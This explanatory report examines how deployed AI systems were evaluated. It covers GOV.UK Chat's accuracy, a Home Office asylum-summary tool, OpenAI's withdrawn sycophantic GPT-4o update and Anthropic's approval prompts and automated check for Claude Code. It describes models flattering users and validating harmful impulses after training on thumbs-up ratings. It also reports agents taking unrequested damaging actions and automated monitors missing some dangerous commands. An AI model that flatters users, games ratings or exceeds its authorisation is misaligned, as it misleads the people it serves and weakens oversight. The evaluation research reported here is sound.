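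The web pilot also compared GOV.UK Chat with search, a comparison missing in 2023. According to DSIT, users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the site, but only comparable to the site's own search. They found it a better starting point for exploring a topic, because it draws on several pages at once. These results are more modest than the pilots' headline finding that GOV.UK Chat offers a faster way to get answers.

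### How good were the results?

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% across all topics. Experts and automated tools both scored the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were correct but incomplete. Better models and the team's own changes both contributed to the improvement, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

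Out of 100 questions within its scope, the chatbot would answer 88 and leave 12 unanswered. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the answers it gives, about 79 of those 88 answers would be accurate and 9 inaccurate.

The user ratings are much less precise. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The only app survey in its list of methods had 45 responses, and the percentages fit that number, since 33 out of 45 is 73% and 29 out of 45 is 64%. If those are the responses behind the figures, the 95% margin of error for usefulness is

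1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 45) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percentage points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 86%. For satisfaction the margin is 14 points, which gives a range from 50% to 78%.

In 2023, a prototype that the team considered too inaccurate to release scored nearly 70% and just under 65%. The ratings therefore provide no evidence that users were happier with the far more accurate version. They may have been, but 45 responses were too few to show it. The margin of error also accounts only for chance. If 45 was the total number of responses, about 7% of the people in the app pilot answered, and people who choose to fill in a survey may like or dislike a product more than the rest do.

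The team seems to have based its decision to release on more than these ratings. It also had the accuracy scores, and its filters had blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply during the pilots. The team then opened the chatbot to all app users in March 2026 without announcing it. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by the public launch seven weeks later, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance had stayed at the level of the pilot. The soft launch was a sensible last step because it let the team observe ordinary users before publicity brought in many more.

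### The missing number

In its accounts of the pilots, the team doesn't report how often users acted on a wrong answer, how often they opened the source links, or whether they opened them more often when an answer was wrong. The six criteria for judging changes all concern the chatbot's output, so a version that gave slightly better answers but made people much less likely to check them would have passed.

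The 99 usability tests could have provided at least a rough estimate of how often users accept wrong answers. With five tasks each, the tests produced up to 495 attempts. If one answer in ten was inaccurate, about 50 attempts would have involved a wrong answer without the researchers planting any. If the team had recorded what participants concluded in those cases, it could have estimated the share who accepted the error to within about 14 percentage points. That would have been enough to distinguish a service whose users catch most errors from one whose users catch almost none. The team may have recorded these conclusions without publishing them.

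A breakdown of accuracy by topic is also unpublished. The chatbot could average 90% and still do much worse on one topic, and a wrong answer about a tax bill usually does more harm than one about an office's opening hours. Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. The pilot findings include no comparison with human advisers.

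### Errors after launch

Outside testers soon found mistakes, mostly about tax, which was one of the most popular topics. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports some good answers, including one on whether a person with £5,000 in bank interest needs to file a tax return. But when the testers asked the chatbot whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, its answer was no. In fact, the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large sum.

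Another tester asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back the winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total income. The answer later suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct page, but the group worried that people would stop reading after the first line. The group found the chatbot less accurate than the official figure of 90%, but acknowledged that its own sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

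Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, made similar criticisms in The Times. Public Sector Network describes one of his examples, in which a user earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them. In fact, people with income over £100,000 are ineligible. The rise would have taken this user's earnings exactly to the limit, so any other income could have made them ineligible, and the answer gave them no reason to check. Think Digital Partners (2026) reports that Neidle's examples also included wrong guidance on capital gains tax.

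The department rejected the criticism, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). The disagreement may be partly about standards, since an answer can be a defensible reply to the literal question and still mislead the person who asked it. But under the team's own rule, an answer isn't accurate if it leaves out a condition in the published guidance.

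The consumer organisation Which? found omissions too. When asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot gave the main rules correctly but didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also refused several times to say how to reduce inheritance tax, because it isn't allowed to give advice. These refusals are frustrating but less risky than a confident but incomplete answer.

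Users find omissions harder to catch than false statements, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Any test that plants errors in GOV.UK Chat's answers should therefore include answers that leave out a condition, as well as answers that give a wrong figure.

Which? explains that users who miss such an error and act on the wrong answer still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. The tax authority is sometimes bound by its own incorrect advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on it. Which? thinks users are unlikely to succeed with this argument because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers. The warnings meant to protect users from errors could therefore make it harder for them to get redress.

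### The Home Office's asylum summaries

People mostly use GOV.UK Chat to ask about their own affairs. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has given its staff an AI tool whose errors would affect the asylum applicant rather than the person using it. The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworker who decides the claim.

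The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used an AI tool in the first and 45 in the second, and each pilot had a comparison group of 15. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups.

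The pilot could not show whether caseworkers would catch a bad summary, because specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants, but a seeded-error test would have deliberately shown caseworkers some faulty summaries. The evaluators explored overreliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of whether they have been influenced, as the students who debugged code with a misleading chatbot showed. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a summary had to search the whole transcript.

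The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely in the early stages. All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. That October, the digital rights group Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. It found higher error rates in live use than in the pilot. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the detailed figures.

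| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All, before caseworkers saw them | 203, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review; 15% failed again at a second |
| Reasons for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to grips with the case, or a low score for consistency |

The last row weakens the comparison. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the marking rule for live summaries, which the Home Office disclosed in September. A summary can now fail for being unhelpful, which wasn't a stated reason in the pilot. Specialists also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score on that can't make it fail. The live test is therefore stricter in one respect and more lenient in another, so nobody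 can tell from the published figures whether the tool has become worse.

The drop in checking is easier to establish. In the pilot, specialists stopped every bad summary they found from reaching a caseworker. If the 15% rate held across all 70,000 cases, the tool would have produced about 10,000 unfit summaries in four months, and specialists would have seen almost none of them. In the same period, caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for problems with the tool, so they either rarely noticed faults or rarely reported them.

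The department says that caseworkers make the decisions. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a copy of a written answer from April, the minister Alex Norris says that it is not possible to decide a claim with the tool, which only assists. Ministers also say that caseworkers read every document. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes are time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review. This is probably too strong, since caseworkers in the pilot said the summary helped them find their way around a case, and people read faster when they know what to look for. But nobody has published a test of whether they read as carefully.

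After the October report, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. More detail from the pilots may not emerge soon, because the information regulator ruled in June that the department could withhold further material about how it evaluated them (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

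## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

ChatGPT had far more users than GOV.UK Chat, about 500 million a week in April 2025 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could therefore quickly collect a lot of evidence on how people responded to a new version. That month it tested an update on a small number of users, found that they seemed to like it, and released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days.

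The updated model was too sycophantic. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. A chatbot can be sycophantic about facts, for example by agreeing that Nice is the capital of France, or about the users themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind *social sycophancy*. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with the statement but still validates the person. OpenAI found that its update not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

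### A launch on conflicting evidence

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

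Before the launch, OpenAI had put the update through its usual review.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some testers felt that it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
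| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither had led to a test that a new version had to pass.

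OpenAI had to weigh good test results and apparently happy users against the unease of a few experts. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post about OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

The mistake was harder to see at the time because the experts' complaint was vague, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Someone will probably dislike something about every new version, so a company that stopped for every such complaint would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated what the testers had noticed. For example, it could have written a few hundred messages in which the user was clearly in the wrong, sent them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each version's replies supported the user.

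### Why the ratings were misleading

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he was right to miss his brother's wedding over an unpaid debt. One version says he was right to protect himself, and another suggests he call his brother. He gives the first a thumbs-up. OpenAI receives this sincere rating within seconds, but if the brothers are no longer speaking a year later, the A/B test will not record it. Side-by-side preference ratings also miss such later outcomes. Usage patterns are ambiguous too, because someone who returns every evening may be getting good advice or becoming dependent.

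OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, *reward signals* score them, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company then used thumbs ratings to help decide whether to release the model. Because the model had been partly trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, a good score was weak evidence that its advice had improved.

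This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the ratings were probably not the only cause. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. The company's account gives no figures for the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version.

Cheng and colleagues measured the same problem in experiments. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention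 to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with a disapproving one.

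| What participants rated | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

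A company that relied on ratings and return visits would see results like those in the last three rows and conclude that the sycophantic version was better. The first two rows show the harm, but a company would learn about it only by asking users about the conflict. Participants' letters to the other person also showed the harm. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

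Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't protect them from its influence. A less friendly tone didn't protect them either. Some participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reported two of the three experiments. The third, which tested labeling replies as human or AI, found the same pattern.

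The experiments have no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. People may therefore have rated the disapproving replies lower partly because they dislike being told off. A reply that raised the other person's point of view without passing judgement might score better. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. Still, the preference for approving replies fits Naveed and Fain's finding that people were less satisfied with an accurate assistant than with a flattering one.

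### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch. Indirect measurements or qualitative evidence would be enough, even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try a model early and give feedback.

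It is hard to decide when qualitative evidence should block a launch because a tester's feeling that something is off can't have a pass mark the way a test score can. Someone still has to judge how much unease is enough. One solution would be to set a rule for how to respond to testers' concerns. For example, if two testers independently report the same concern, the release could wait until it has been specifically tested.

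OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report for a model released that August, describes a sycophancy score that the company used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's replies to free users and 75% less common in its replies to paying users.

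Checking the replies for sycophancy was better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it used the same kind of live test to look for the problem directly. However, a model trained to do well on a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer recognises. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how much the scoring in its tests differed from the scoring in training.

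In October 2025, OpenAI created a set of difficult conversations to test for emotional reliance, meaning whether the model encouraged unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% with the August version to 97.6% with the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were handling badly, so the lower figure doesn't mean that half of all ordinary replies were unacceptable, but it does show that OpenAI launched the August version without measuring a serious weakness.

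By November, the test was part of the standard review before a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version. Early A/B tests suggested the same, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate. The decision may have been reasonable, since the model still did better than the August version. But the card gives no pass mark, and the release shows that a worse result on a standard test doesn't necessarily stop a launch.

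Confidence was low partly because the problem was rare. Suppose one reply in 2,000 encourages unhealthy attachment. A sample of 10,000 replies from the old version would contain about five. If 10,000 replies from the new version contained eight, the problem might have become 60% more common, or the difference might easily be due to chance. Small A/B tests are therefore much better at detecting changes in common behaviour, such as flattery, than in rare but serious failures.

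OpenAI has since made its prepared tests more realistic. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long conversations in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes and tries to draw out bad replies. This should avoid one weakness of the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, who were easier to help than real people. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during live tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which the model did better than its predecessor.

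It is harder to check whether OpenAI kept its other promises. There appears to be no public account of the opt-in alpha phase taking place. Outsiders can't easily tell whether testers' concerns have ever stopped a launch, because OpenAI doesn't need to publish a system card for a model it never releases.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o itself. OpenAI had planned to retire it when it released GPT-5, but kept it available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that the launch of GPT-5 showed how strongly people can bond with these models even if they have no delusions about them.

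### A four-week trial of loneliness and dependence

All of OpenAI's new tests score what the model writes. Researchers have to follow users over time to find out how the model affects them. A month before the April update, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published a randomised trial that did this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

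The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of chatbot and three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. Participants talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal topic, such as how history had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the person's life.

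On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it by the end. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, which is another reason not to treat a rising trust score as good news.

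After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on dependence than those who used text, on a five-point scale, and people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but to less dependence. A team relying on intuition might well have expected an expressive voice and personal topics to create the most dependence.

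These results have several limits:

- No group went without a chatbot, so the average changes could reflect the season or the holidays.
- The researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Someone who goes through a break-up in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more for that reason.
- Voice users spent more time with the chatbot than text users (5.56 and 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35). Adjusting for time therefore removes part of what the voices did, and makes the comparison less secure than a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups.
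- Average use was only 5.32 minutes a day, and most people began with little dependence, so the trial can say less about very heavy users.

The trial also didn't compare a sycophantic model with a more balanced one, so it couldn't have predicted the April failure. But a similar trial could compare the current version of a chatbot with a proposed update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. A four-week trial before each would have been possible, though it would have delayed every release by at least a month. Some harms may also take longer than four weeks to appear.

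Another group of researchers ran a trial closer to this design. For three weeks, 1,015 people used a chatbot that was sycophantic, balanced or challenging. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the 95,405 messages and counted how often people asked the chatbot to judge or decide a personal matter for them. People did this in 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The gap didn't grow over the three weeks. Since the challenging chatbot had about the same effect as the sycophantic one, sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts when a chatbot takes a firm position in either direction.

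### Donated chat histories

*Data donation*, in which people download their own chat histories and share them with researchers, can reveal years of past use, whereas a trial can follow people only from the day they join. For their main study, Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026.

Google's Gemini model labelled each message. It separated requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help in thinking, such as asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair. Each kind had four roles, and messages that fitted none of them, such as factual questions, got a separate label. Participants received a summary of their own habits and chose whether to share the labels. The researchers never kept the conversations, although the tool sent them to Gemini.

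Before seeing the summary, participants ranked the ways they thought they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from picking at random among the eight roles. When a verdict-seeking role was among a person's three most common uses, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles in which people asked for help in thinking. A survey alone would therefore have made these users look more independent than they were.

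After seeing their results, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. Nineteen planned to ask it for fewer verdicts. One person "felt a little gross" after learning how often they had asked AI what to do.

The histories also appear to show growing reliance, but the result depends on the denominator, as it does with overreliance rates. Among personal questions, the odds that the same person would ask for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. As a share of all messages, requests for verdicts didn't rise reliably, partly because people asked AI to write fewer personal messages for them. Total use doubled each year, so people still asked for many more verdicts.

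The sample is small and unusual. Of 932 people who started the first survey, 139 met the requirements, which included regular personal use of ChatGPT or Claude, and 52 completed the study. People with something embarrassing in their history may be the least willing to share it. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a 2026 study, describes a similar loss of participants among users of companion chatbots, which are built to act as friends or partners. Of 303 people who had answered a survey, 167 agreed to donate conversations, and 130 provided complete enough records to analyse.

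The labels are also imperfect. The AI model's labels matched one human expert's on 72% of a test sample and another's on 74%, and participants may have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them. Nearly all participants accepted the summary as accurate, but this is weak confirmation because people often accept what an AI tells them.

More importantly, people who ask for a verdict may not follow it. Someone may ask ChatGPT whether to leave a job, dislike the answer and realise that they want to stay. The histories don't show what people did next, and most personal questions have no correct answer to compare with their choice. The researchers also didn't check whether the 19 people who planned to change their habits did so.

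## Claude Code's approval prompts

AI agents can leave a clearer record of reliance than chat histories do, because the user often has to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads files, changes code and runs commands on a developer's computer to complete a task the developer describes, such as fixing a bug. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

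When the agent tries to delete what appears to be a folder of temporary files, the approval prompt shows the delete command and the folder's location, and the developer allows or refuses the command. To decide well, the developer has to check whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a customer database. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of such decisions in a day, often in the middle of other work.

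In 2026, Anthropic measured how well people decide whether to approve Claude Code's actions. It then changed the default to a mode in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

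That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it, because most requests are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the developer should refuse 30 of them. A developer who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does one who refuses 30 at random without reading any. If fewer than 30 requests in 1,000 deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%.

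The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A plan is written in ordinary language, and a developer may reject it for being slow, overcomplicated or not what they had in mind. The 39% suggests that developers read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show how many commands they should have refused.

It is also unclear what the 97% covers. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. A writer for the newsletter The AI Architect noticed that Anthropic doesn't say in either post what it is counting. Users may have become less careful between March and August, or Anthropic may have counted different prompts.

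Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures show that people find the approval prompts a burden, but they don't measure how well people judge the prompts they answer.

An approval rate is more informative alongside a measure of reviewers' effort. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how people review code written by AI agents. As reviewers approved more of it, they wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper treats this as a sign of habit more than earned trust, since reviewers with good reason to trust an agent could approve more of its work and still inspect it as closely. The evidence isn't conclusive, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

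The most direct test is to plant a request that the reviewer should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for organisations that rely on human approval, provided the software blocks the planted action before it can do harm. The paper also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse or edit a proposal.

### One dangerous command per session

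Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. This was a seeded error, like the wrong advice in the two-step experiments, except that it appeared in a request to act.

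Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The sample was large enough to show that people like these, in these conditions, miss dangerous commands most of the time.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If the late commands went mostly to people who clicked quickly enough to get through 50 prompts, part of the drop may be due to differences between the testers. Choosing the moment at random would remove this doubt.

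The 5% is also close to the 3% of all prompts that real users refuse. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were almost as likely to approve a dangerous command as a harmless one. Anthropic doesn't report that rate, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length. A tester and the check both judged every command, so their decisions can be compared command by command. Anthropic gives the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures are calculated by subtraction.

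| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester's and the check's decisions differed on 806 commands. The check's decision was safer for 800 of them, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The table also shows that a human reviewer would have added little to the check. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands also looked less alarming to people.

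### The new default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started with automated review unless the user had chosen another default. Large organisations and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Newer versions of Claude Code now usually start sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code with automated review, whatever the plan.

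Users can switch back to manual mode, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study gives some reason to doubt this advice, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone who turns on manual review for one risky change may well pay more attention than the testers did, but the study didn't test that.

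Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The August post adds that business customers who use automated review produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). A company with such interests can still run a sound study, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish about its own product.

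### How well the study supports the decision

The test could underestimate or overestimate how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may look harder at a delete command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, and real developers have deadlines and distractions. Still, to match the automated check, developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often in their own work as the testers did.

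The testers' expertise matters too, because someone who can't read a shell command is unlikely to recognise a dangerous one. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its post, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes a chart caption that calls them developers. The post doesn't describe their experience.

A more serious limitation is that the study compared the check with only one kind of prompt. People did badly with that prompt but might do better with others. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information.

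*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, and some cases involved both problems. One prompt was for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allowed every command in the script. A prompt with the warning "this will permanently delete 4,000 files" might have worked better than one with only the command, but Anthropic reports no test of such a prompt.

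The study also doesn't cover safe actions that the check blocks by mistake, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and that version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones.

If an agent attempted 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the check would stop about nine of the dangerous actions and block about 40 safe ones at the rates above. People who behaved like the testers would stop one or two of the dangerous actions. If they also refused 3% of all requests, as real users do, they would refuse about 300, nearly all of them safe. Some of those refusals would still be useful, because people also refuse actions that are harmless but not what they wanted. These rates come from different groups and different versions of the check, so the example is only a rough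 guide, but it suggests that wrongly blocked actions are a minor drawback for most users.

Anthropic acknowledged that the check might be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The March version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The August study doesn't rule this out. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, a refusal rate of 13.6% could mean about one person in seven is always careful, or that everyone is careful about one time in seven. In the first case, the new default could make some people less safe. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would help distinguish the two, although testers might become suspicious after the first.

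### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model rated how harmful each session's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review.

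These were real projects with real consequences, which partly answers the objection about stakes. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. A safety system had also already flagged these sessions, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The company doesn't say how many sessions it examined. A fairer comparison would randomly assign new users to one mode or the other and count the harmful actions in each group.

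Willison accepted the main conclusion, writing that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

### How developers say they decide

Independent researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked developers what they do when a prompt appears. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

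| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They would never grant full administrator access | 56.1% |

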